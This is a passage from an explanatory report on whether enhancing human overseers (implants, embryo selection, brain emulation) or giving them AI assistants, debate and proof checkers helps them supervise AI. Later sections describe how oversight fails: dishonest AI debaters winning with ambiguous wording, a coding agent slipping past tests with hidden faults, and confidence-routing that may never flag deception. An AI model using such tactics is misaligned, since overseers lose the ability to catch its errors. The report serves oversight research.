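|---|---|---|
| Typing at 45 words a minute | 20 seconds | 30 |
| Implant at 56 words a minute | 16 seconds | 31 |
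| Dictation at 150 words a minute | 6 seconds | 34 |
| A perfect implant with no delay | 0 seconds | 36 |

A microphone provides most of the benefit that a perfect implant could. Overseers spend the rest of their time reading and judging, and nobody has found a way to put a page of text into the brain faster than a person can read it. Jiang argues that a device couldn't upload a skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the individual's hands, senses and practice. He leaves open whether a device could write facts or concepts into the brain. That would be more useful to an overseer, but nobody has demonstrated it in a person.

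### Thought-to-text without surgery

The optimists expect progress to come from better software and far more data. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, a company training models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), Bashkansky predicts that within a couple of years people will talk to AI mainly by thinking. Bashkansky also predicts that by 2030 AI models will receive encoded thoughts directly, including mental images that are hard to put into words, and that by 2035 devices that write to the brain will make people think faster even with their AI switched off.

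She argues that a company can collect much more data without surgery, because few people want a chip in their brain but many will wear a headband. The headband's signals are noisy, but she suggests that a language model with information about what someone is working on could fill in much of what the headband misses, as a map and a planned route make up for a poor GPS signal in a city. She reports that Conduit's predictions improve linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, and she sees no sign yet of a limit for most kinds of recording.

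A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each further gain requires much more data than the last. If a similarity score rose by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in data, going from 0.4 to 0.6 would take a hundred times as many hours of data. Conduit's score also measures how close the predicted text is in meaning to what the person wrote. "Release the model" and "don't release the model" may score as similar because they share a subject, but confusing them would be a serious mistake for an overseer. Bashkansky works for the company, and these are its own results.

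Thought-to-text relies on a language model, which makes it practical but also risky for oversight. The weaker the brain signal, the more of the text comes from what the model predicts a person would probably think. A record of the reviewer's judgement could then be partly an AI's prediction of it. The director could test for this by feeding the decoder brain signals recorded at a different moment. If the text still looks like a sensible verdict on the file, it didn't come from the reviewer.

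In Bashkansky's picture of 2027, the system sends her thoughts automatically. While she makes coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and an AI agent starts updating a chart for it. This may delight a researcher with many small tasks. In oversight, however, it would remove the step Jiang considers essential, in which a person confirms a thought before anyone acts on it. Restoring that step makes the system safer but slower, which reduces its advantage over speaking into a microphone.

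The best argument for the technology is that it would make asking questions nearly effortless. If reviewers only have to feel puzzled by a chart to get an explanation, they may ask about details they would otherwise let pass. The laboratory can measure this benefit before buying any headbands by giving reviewers a voice assistant and counting how many more faults they catch.

### Growing extra brain tissue

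Some writers conclude that if the brain is the bottleneck, people need more brain. Brain organoids are small clusters of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares adding organoids, adding a computer interface and adding both, as ways of keeping up with AI. In his model, the capacity of AI grows exponentially:

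Φ_AI(t) = Φ_AI(0) × e^(kt)

Here t is time and k is the growth rate. A person starts with a fixed capacity, Φ_H, and each technology adds to it. Kitamura assumes that a decision is authentically the person's own only if the crucial processing happens in their brain. An interface can add unlimited computing power, but the brain can exchange only so much information with it, which limits the decisions that the person can genuinely make. This resembles Jiang's point about confirmation. Organoids count as part of the brain and raise the limit, but the larger they grow, the more they threaten the person's identity.

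The model then has three stages. In the first, people need no help. In the second, AI has overtaken them, and either interfaces or organoids are enough for them to keep up. In the third, AI has passed the limit of what interfaces can provide, and only organoids or a combination of the two will work. Kitamura prefers the combination because the computer supplies some of the capacity, so the organoid can be smaller.

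These conclusions follow almost entirely from Kitamura's assumptions. He assumes that interfaces can enhance people only up to a limit and that organoids have no such limit, so organoids must eventually do more. He uses no data on what an organoid can do, and he adds brain tissue and computing power together as if they were the same kind of thing. Combining an organoid with a computer makes the organoid smaller than it would otherwise be, but if AI grows without limit and people must keep up, the organoid must still grow without limit, and so must the risk to identity.

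Matching an AI with a thousand times the capacity of one person would take about 1.3 tonnes of brain tissue, if capacity rose in proportion to the amount of tissue. Today's organoids are a few millimetres across, partly because cells in the middle of larger ones get too little oxygen. Kitamura acknowledges that connecting organoids and interfaces to the human brain is a task for future research. He also acknowledges that his model leaves out how quickly the technology could develop, which matters more than the theoretical limit for anyone trying to keep pace with AI.

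Living tissue may have a more modest use in connecting the brain to a device. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body lie on the surface of the brain and grow into it. Electrodes or a camera would read these neurons, and light would send signals to them. This could avoid the damage done when a robot pushes threads into the cortex. But the added neurons would only carry signals and would do none of the reviewer's thinking, and a patent is not evidence that the design works in people.

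## Embryo selection, gene editing and brain emulation

Drugs, brain stimulation and implants fall far short of strong enhancement, so people who hope for it often turn to reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genes of future children. It can't help the director's forty reviewers, because it works before birth. Its advocates want it for a later generation of safety researchers, so they have to show that the gain would be large and that those researchers would grow up in time.

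### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in a laboratory and transfers an embryo to the womb. If the clinic reads each embryo's DNA, the parents can choose the one with the highest polygenic score, a prediction based on many small genetic differences.

To build a score for intelligence, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people who have taken cognitive tests. At each position where people's DNA commonly differs, they estimate how strongly one version goes with higher test results. A person carries zero, one or two copies of that version. The score adds up the copies (c), each weighted by its estimate (w):

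score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

If three positions have weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.08 IQ points, an embryo with two copies at the first position and one at each of the others scores 0.17. Real scores for intelligence use very many positions because each has a tiny effect.

The weights are correlations, and some of them reflect family background. For example, parents with certain genes may also provide a different home. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* attributes about half of the scores' predictive power to differences between families. That half is useless for choosing among one couple's embryos because they all have the same parents.

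### Why the best of ten is only slightly better

Embryos from the same couple also differ less than strangers do. In the model that Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used, the variance of scores among a couple's embryos is half the variance in the population. The expected gain over an average embryo is then

gain = σ × r × m(n) / √2

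Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 for IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and the trait. m(n) is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Karavani and colleagues tested a genetic score for intelligence on 919 young Greek men. The score explained 4.3 percent of the variation in their test results, which means a correlation of √0.043, or 0.207. Multiplying by 15, the standard deviation of IQ, gives 3.1 points, and dividing by √2 gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points among a couple's embryos. The best of five embryos should be about 1.16 standard deviations, or 2.6 points, above their average. The researchers' simulations gave about 2.5 points for five embryos, the typical number from one round of IVF, and about 3 for ten.

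Five years earlier, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. They assumed a spread of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which in the formula corresponds to a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. The newest commercial figures lie between the two estimates. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the American company Nucleus presented a model in September 2026 that explained about 19 percent of the variation among siblings. The table applies the formula to all three.

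| Score | Variation explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 7 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points | 15 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption, 2014 | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 24 points |

Better scores help more than extra embryos, but both have diminishing returns. Explaining four times as much variation doubles the gain. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 also roughly doubles it. (Karavani and colleagues put that increase at 1.7 times, using a simpler approximation.)

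Nucleus advertises a larger number, an average difference of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. But parents who don't select would get an average embryo, not the lowest. The company estimates a gain of 7.2 points over an average embryo, which is close to the formula's result. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, which avoids the problem of differences between families, but nobody has measured the IQ of children born after this kind of selection.

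Critics expect smaller gains. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the upper bound at about 6 points from ten embryos, and compares this with the difference of about 8 points that one person can show between two tests. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the ceiling for scores based on common genetic differences at 9 points. But after allowing for the eggs, embryos and pregnancies that IVF patients lose, Branwen estimated that the technology of 2016 would add only 0.39 to 0.68 points.

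An average gain also guarantees little for any one child. Karavani and colleagues consider a couple of average intelligence who choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15 percent of the variation. Even if the score and the parents' IQs together captured all the genetic influence on intelligence, there would be a 95 percent chance that the child's IQ fell between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance that it was below average. For height, the researchers checked the scores against large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of them, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

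Carmi Lab lists other factors that reduce the gain. Older mothers produce fewer viable embryos, and the gain drops quickly with fewer than five. Scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. Parents who also select against disease have less room to select for IQ. Selecting for IQ may also raise the risk of anorexia and autism, which are genetically linked to IQ. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen replies that the link with autism is slight, that most psychiatric conditions become less common as IQ rises, and that parents could select against the exceptions.

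Professional bodies advise against selling the service. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics shouldn't offer polygenic screening because there wasn't enough evidence that it was beneficial and safe. In September 2026, a self-regulatory body for American advertising found that Nucleus hadn't shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, and recommended that the company change or withdraw some claims. Nucleus said it would appeal. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that the company still offers predictions about intelligence.

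The strongest argument for small gains is that they add up across a population. If everyone in a generation gained 5 IQ points and the spread stayed the same, the number of people above 145 would rise from about 1,350 to 3,830 per million. But this would require nearly all parents to use IVF. If only one birth in 50 involved selection, the number would rise to about 1,400 per million.

### Many rounds of selection or many edits

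A single round of embryo selection can't provide strong enhancement. To gain 30 IQ points with the Nucleus model, a couple would need about 15 billion embryos, assuming that scores still follow a bell curve at that extreme. Even if a genetic score explained half of the variation in IQ, they would need about 20,000.

Iterated embryo selection would replace one enormous choice with several small ones. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in an online reference work, credits Shulman with describing the idea in 2009. Laboratory staff would repeat a cycle:

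1. Read the embryos' DNA and select those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Start again, and transfer an embryo to the womb only after the last round.

Five rounds at 7 points each would add about 35 points. They would take about two years of laboratory work, since the first round uses ordinary embryos, compared with a century for four human generations.

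In practice, later rounds would probably add less, because each round leaves fewer genetic differences to select from. The score might also fail for combinations of genes that no living person has. Another drawback is social: each of the 32 original parents would contribute only about 3 percent of the child's DNA, because the laboratory would have to start with 16 couples to avoid inbreeding over five rounds.

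Other proposals could start from a single couple. In iterated meiotic selection, the laboratory would choose among the half-sets of DNA that cells produce as they become eggs or sperm, without making embryos each time. In chromosome selection, it would assemble a genome from the best chromosomes of several cells. Iterated editing would use CRISPR, a tool that changes DNA at a chosen place, to alter stem cells in batches.

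The risk of error grows with the number of edits. Suppose each edit adds 0.2 IQ points and has a 0.5 percent chance of causing serious damage elsewhere in the DNA. A gain of 30 points would take 150 edits, and only 47 percent of cells would escape serious damage. The laboratory would have to test cells after each batch of edits and continue with the undamaged ones. It would also need to know which variants cause higher intelligence. A variant that sits near the responsible one on the chromosome can help to predict IQ, but changing it would not raise it.

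All these methods depend on turning the finished cells into healthy children. Benson-Tilsen prefers growing eggs and sperm from stem cells, which would also give the DNA the chemical marks that an embryo needs to develop normally. Researchers have produced eggs this way in mice. *Iterated embryo selection* calls this step the main technical obstacle, and reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first human birth from such cells in the mid-2030s. In the surveys it cites, between 13 and 28 percent of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that IVF had similarly low approval before the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

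| Step | Has anyone done it in humans? |
|---|---|
| Choosing an embryo by polygenic score | Yes, but nobody has measured the effect on adult IQ |
| Editing a single gene in an embryo | Yes, a Chinese scientist announced the first births in 2018 |
| Producing a child from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells | No |
| Selecting embryos over several laboratory generations | No |
| Making a hundred or more edits and producing a child | No |

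### Editing or copying an adult brain

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. *If Anyone Builds It* lists a 2023 analysis by Denecke and Korpan, who argue that adults might become significantly more intelligent by using CRISPR on their own brains.

Gene editing in an embryo has to change only one cell or a few. In an adult, it has to reach a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, crossing the barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain, without provoking the immune system. Some genes also affect intelligence by guiding how the brain develops, and changing those in an adult would be too late to alter that development. The polygenic scores don't show which genes these are, because they are based on comparisons of people who have carried their variants since conception.

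Benson-Tilsen adds that a developing brain can compensate for small disturbances, but an adult brain has lost much of that flexibility and may not adjust to a change that comes after its structure has settled.

In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. In principle, they could then copy a safety researcher a thousand times or run the copies faster than the original. This would remove the main disadvantage Carlsmith sees in enhanced people compared with AI researchers.

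In 2024, researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a model would need, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes as the brain learns. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation would work but would take longer than reprogenetics and be very dangerous.

Emulation also undermines the reason for preferring human overseers to AI. An emulated reviewer would be software that its owner could copy, alter or switch off. Small errors in the scan might change the reviewer's motives, so the laboratory would have a second powerful computer system to oversee.

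### When the first enhanced researchers would start work

A commenter on *New cause area* estimates that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Ordinary embryo selection is already available, so the first people selected using today's polygenic scores could start work around 2050, with an average gain of perhaps 5 IQ points.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that $200 million to $1 billion might produce strong reprogenetics within 5 to 10 years. Adding a year for treatment and pregnancy and 20 to 25 years for growing up and training gives 26 to 36 years, so the first researchers would start work between the early 2050s and the early 2060s. This estimate assumes enough money, no legal delay and parents willing to go first. Another commenter expects doctors to wait until a lightly modified generation has grown up healthy before attempting gains of 20 or 30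 points, and guesses that the whole process would take about 50 years.

Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years, but he rejects confident predictions that it will. He argues that today's models get most of their abilities from human examples, learn far less efficiently than people, and are poor at producing new concepts. He also expects AI to do little to speed up the most important research, because coding isn't what holds that research back. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents found in 88 hours is hard to reconcile with his claim about new concepts. The proof makes planning for a 30-year wait riskier, though it doesn't settle how soon AGI will come.

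### What ten years' acceleration is worth

Benson-Tilsen's main reply is that reprogenetics is worth speeding up even if AGI will probably come too soon for it. Suppose dangerous AI has the same chance, h, of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already. Then

chance of no dangerous AI in t years = (1 − h)^t

Suppose also that enhanced people make the world permanently safe as soon as they have done their work. If extra effort brings that moment forward from year 50 to year 40, the benefit is the chance that dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived between those years:

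benefit = (1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

Benson-Tilsen works this out for yearly chances of 10 and 5 percent. The table adds two lower rates.

| Yearly chance | No dangerous AI by year 40 | No dangerous AI by year 50 | Benefit in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.48% | 0.52% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 12.85% | 7.69% | 5.16 |
| 2% | 44.57% | 36.42% | 8.15 |
| 1% | 66.90% | 60.50% | 6.40 |

The arithmetic is right, and lowering a risk to everyone alive by one percentage point matters a great deal. But if the yearly chance is 10 percent, the acceleration only lowers the total risk from 99.5 to 98.5 percent. The benefit is largest when the yearly chance is about 2 percent. A halt to AI development that lowered the yearly chance that far would therefore make reprogenetics more valuable, and would do far more good by itself.

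The ten years are also an assumption. If safety came only one year sooner, in year 49 instead of year 50, the benefit would be 0.06 percentage points at a yearly chance of 10 percent and 0.4 points at 5 percent. If dangerous AI had only a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, all these benefits would halve.

A constant yearly risk is a convenient assumption but an unlikely one. If the danger is concentrated in the next few years, acceleration helps less. With a yearly risk of 20 percent for 15 years and 5 percent afterwards, ten years' acceleration reduces the total risk by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 5.2 if the yearly risk is 5 percent throughout.

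Uncertainty about the rate has the opposite effect. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the true rate is 20 percent a year and a 20 percent chance that it is 2 percent. Putting the average rate, 16.4 percent, into the formula gives a benefit of only 0.06 points. Calculating the benefit for each case and then averaging gives 1.6 points, about 25 times as much. Nearly all of this benefit comes from the unlikely case in which AI develops slowly. Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore strongest when it treats enhancement as a hedge against being wrong about the pace of AI, and the belief that AGI will probably come soon isn't enough to refute it.

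The assumption that enhancement brings safety is harder to defend. If enhanced people had only a 20 percent chance of making the world safe, the benefit at a 5 percent yearly chance of dangerous AI would fall from 5.2 percentage points to 1.0. They might also speed up dangerous AI. Suppose the world would become safe at year 50 without them. With them, there is a 20 percent chance that it becomes safe at year 40 instead, but the yearly chance of dangerous AI rises from 5 to 6 percent from year 30 onwards. The overall chance of avoiding dangerous AI then falls from 7.7 to 7.3 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a small increase in the yearly danger can outweigh a substantial chance of reaching safety sooner.

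No one can assign the children to safety work either. Benson-Tilsen says parents should choose reprogenetics for their child's sake, with no pressure to serve humanity. If one in a hundred enhanced people went into alignment research, a team of forty would require 4,000 enhanced children.

### Whether adult methods would be faster

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says an adult method would be better if it could come sooner, and that he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop one. Without such a project, he expects adult methods to take decades too.

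His best argument is that researchers can study genes by comparing people who already carry different variants, but nobody has comparable data on changes to adult brains. A researcher who tries such a change on a volunteer might wait a year for a single result, and practice on the tests could distort it. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it would make a person better at mathematics. Stem-cell researchers, by contrast, can test most of their steps quickly, in cells or in animals.

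Reprogenetics also has customers. IVF has already produced millions of children, and parents who want to avoid disease in their children will pay for much of the technology needed to select for intelligence. Benson-Tilsen sees no comparable market for brain editing or implants.

Whether an adult method would arrive before the first reprogenetic researchers depends on how many rounds of experiments it takes. If each round lasts three years, ten rounds would take 30 years, and the method would arrive at about the same time as those researchers. With five rounds, it would arrive in 15 years and could go to people who already know the field. Nobody knows how many rounds are needed, because no adult method has yet produced a large gain that researchers could build on.

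Benson-Tilsen may also be too optimistic about reprogenetics. He thinks it probably doesn't need a full trial, from treated embryo to tested adult, because existing people provide the evidence. That is reasonable for a gain of 5 points, because the child would have an ordinary combination of genes. For a gain of 50, doctors and regulators would have good reason to want such a trial, and each one would take about 20 years.

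## AI assistants and training for overseers

Embryo selection would not produce its first safety researchers until around 2050, but the director could give the forty reviewers an AI assistant this month and start a training course soon afterwards, without touching anyone's brain or genes. Drugs or implants would therefore have to offer something that AI assistants and training cannot. Researchers have tested AI assistants on actual checking tasks, with mixed results, but have hardly tested drugs this way.

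### Whether a person adds anything to the AI

Suppose a reviewer finds 60 of 100 faults, an AI checker finds 80, and the reviewer finds 72 when using the checker. The checker has helped the reviewer, but it would find more faults alone. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. On average, people with AI did better than people without it (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (−0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies the partners' relative ability as the decisive factor. Pairs gained 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner and lost 0.54 when the AI was. Most of this evidence came from older kinds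 of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

Generative AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 420 newer papers and found that human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data are probably wrong. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though other features of those experiments might explain this.

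AI also increasingly outperforms the people who review its work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65 percent of the questions on GPQA, a difficult science test. The best AI model scored 39 percent in 2023 and about 94 percent in 2026.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If an AI is better on average but worse on some cases, a laboratory can try to send people only those cases. Jain and colleagues did this in their fact-checking study, where the AI rater, at 87.7 percent, was more accurate than people working alone:

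1. The AI rater researched each sentence and produced up to 50 separate verdicts on it.
2. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of verdicts that agreed became its confidence.
3. If the confidence was above 62 percent, the AI's answer stood.
4. Otherwise, several people rated the sentence and the majority decided.

People judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent, so using the majority's answers raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3 percent. When people also saw web pages and quotations that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 62 percent threshold after seeing that it worked well on the same sentences, and because the people who saw the AI's evidence took part later, when some had already practised.

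The time saved is at least as valuable as the accuracy. At the participants' working speeds, with five or six ratings per sentence, people would need about 420 hours to rate every sentence but only about 105 to rate the doubtful ones. That cuts a reviewer's reading by three-quarters, far more than any drug does.

But nobody reviews the sentences the AI is confident about, and the study's figures imply that it got about 125 of those 1,638 wrong. Even perfect reviewers would therefore have raised overall accuracy only from 91.3 to 93.5 percent, which limits how much any enhancement could improve this arrangement.

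Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using eight sets of questions, including three about deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. Splitting the cases between the AI and the raters gave 69.3 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, so even perfect sorting would have reached only 77.8 percent. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

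The raters were members of the public, and experts might have done better. Still, safety reviewers most need to catch deception, and a system that sorts cases by the AI's confidence may never send them cases of deception. The director should also have reviewers check a random sample of the cases the AI is sure about.

### What an assistant should show

A model can also criticise the answer, listing possible flaws and where they occur. The reviewer then checks each one before deciding. This helps if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are better critics but also produce answers that are harder to criticise, so better critics may not close the gap.

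How much an assistant shows people can matter more than its quality. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of their assistant on the 280 doubtful sentences. Individual participants without help were right 69.3 percent of the time, and those who saw only search results and quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time. No other version reliably improved accuracy.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why. With search results and quotations, participants' accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent where the AI was right, but made participants less accurate than unaided ones where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers. On questions where the AI was least confident, accuracy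 rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions.

One possible explanation is that AI helps more when its output is quick to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the workload of reading scans by 44 percent. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, 50 physicians scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a marked spot on a scan quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

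It would also fit a more favourable result from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), in which people checked a list of legal requirements for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. The AI alone beat unaided people on every requirement, but people with AI assistance matched or beat the AI on most of them and caught most of its mistakes. A laboratory could copy this by asking its assistant for separate, checkable findings instead of an overall verdict.

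### Debate before a human judge

Two copies of a model can argue for opposite answers before a judge. If a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, as proponents hope, the judge can rely on each copy to expose the other's errors.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single adviser argued for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

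The gain is evidence for debate, but it is modest. The judges started at 41.3 percent accuracy, below the 50 percent they would have got by guessing, and after the debate they were still wrong two times in five. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Carro and colleagues recount that in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but did not reliably beat answering directly when everyone had the same information. On claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 percent after debates and from 59.3 to 64.3 percent with a single adviser, though chance could explain the difference between the two gains. UK AISI warns that dishonest debaters have won with ambiguous wording or long arguments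 whose flaws were hard to find.

Enhancement might help people who judge debates, since more able AI judges did better in Engels and colleagues' games. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that the procedure will matter more than the judge's ability to scrutinize arguments. In its procedure, the two sides work together to narrow their disagreement to a small point that a weak judge can verify. If that works, the procedure would give ordinary reviewers much of the benefit of enhancement.

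### Proofs that software can check

For some claims, a proof checker such as Lean can test the argument mechanically, so nobody has to read and judge it. A person writes the claim in a formal language, where each statement has exactly one meaning, and the AI writes a proof in the same language. A small program then checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. This is how software could check the Navier–Stokes proof within a day.

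The overseer still has to read the claim, because a proof checker doesn't test whether it is the right claim to prove. If a laboratory asks only for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The claim also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. Nobody has a formal definition of "honest" or "safe to release", so proof checkers suit graders of mathematics and code much better than people who decide whether to release an AI system.

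A written specification helps even without a full proof. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself, so it tends to miss whatever the AI that wrote the code missed.

When software can't check an AI's answer, a person can test it in rounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) calculates the maximum share of false claims that could get through from two rates, how often a check passes a false claim even when done correctly and how often the person does the check wrongly. If those rates are 20 and 10 percent, at most 30 percent of false claims get through one round, and at most 2.7 percent get through three independent rounds. Better concentration could reduce the person's mistakes, but it wouldn't fix the flaws in the check itself. Repeating the check also doesn't help if every round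 misses the same false claims.

### Automation bias in the data

In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Among very experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 percent when the suggestion was right to 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced ones, it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product's would be, so the drop may differ in practice. An AI can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. For cancers that an AI had missed, ten screening readers found a median of 71 percent by themselves but 39 percent when they used the AI.

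Programmers show the same weakness with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the available tests didn't reveal. Participants missed the fault in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better warning sign, since they averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the fault and 10.8 minutes where they caught it.

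People often rely on signs that are easy to see. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. A full record of the agent's actions may not help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that readers of such records miss small errors with large consequences.

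Average accuracy can hide all this. Suppose reviewers working alone are right on 70 of 100 cases, and an assistant is right on 90. With the assistant, the reviewers are right on 86 of the 90 cases it gets right, but on only 3 of the 10 it gets wrong, down from 7. Their total rises from 70 to 89, even though they catch fewer than half as many of the assistant's errors as before. The director should ask for the reviewers' accuracy on each group of cases separately.

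### When the assistant has the same blind spots

A second checker helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of how far two models' errors overlap beyond chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models count as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on average in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases. If they actually agree in 94 percent, k is 0.67. Both are then wrong in 7 percent of cases, rather than the 1 percent expected from independent errors, so adding the second model removes less than a third of the first one's errors.

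Goel and colleagues refined this measure and found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. AI judges also favoured models that resembled them. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

Buying the assistant from a different company may help less than the director hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models generally. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones,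 while a correlation of 0.2 raises that number to 2.1. This is a reason to keep people in the process even when each is less accurate than the AI.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling, losing a skill because a machine now does the work that maintained it, comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI from the three months before the centres introduced it with those from the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the fall.

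A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while using the AI. Their rate fell to 36.3 percent without it, and after adjustment for differences between patients they were no better than at the start.

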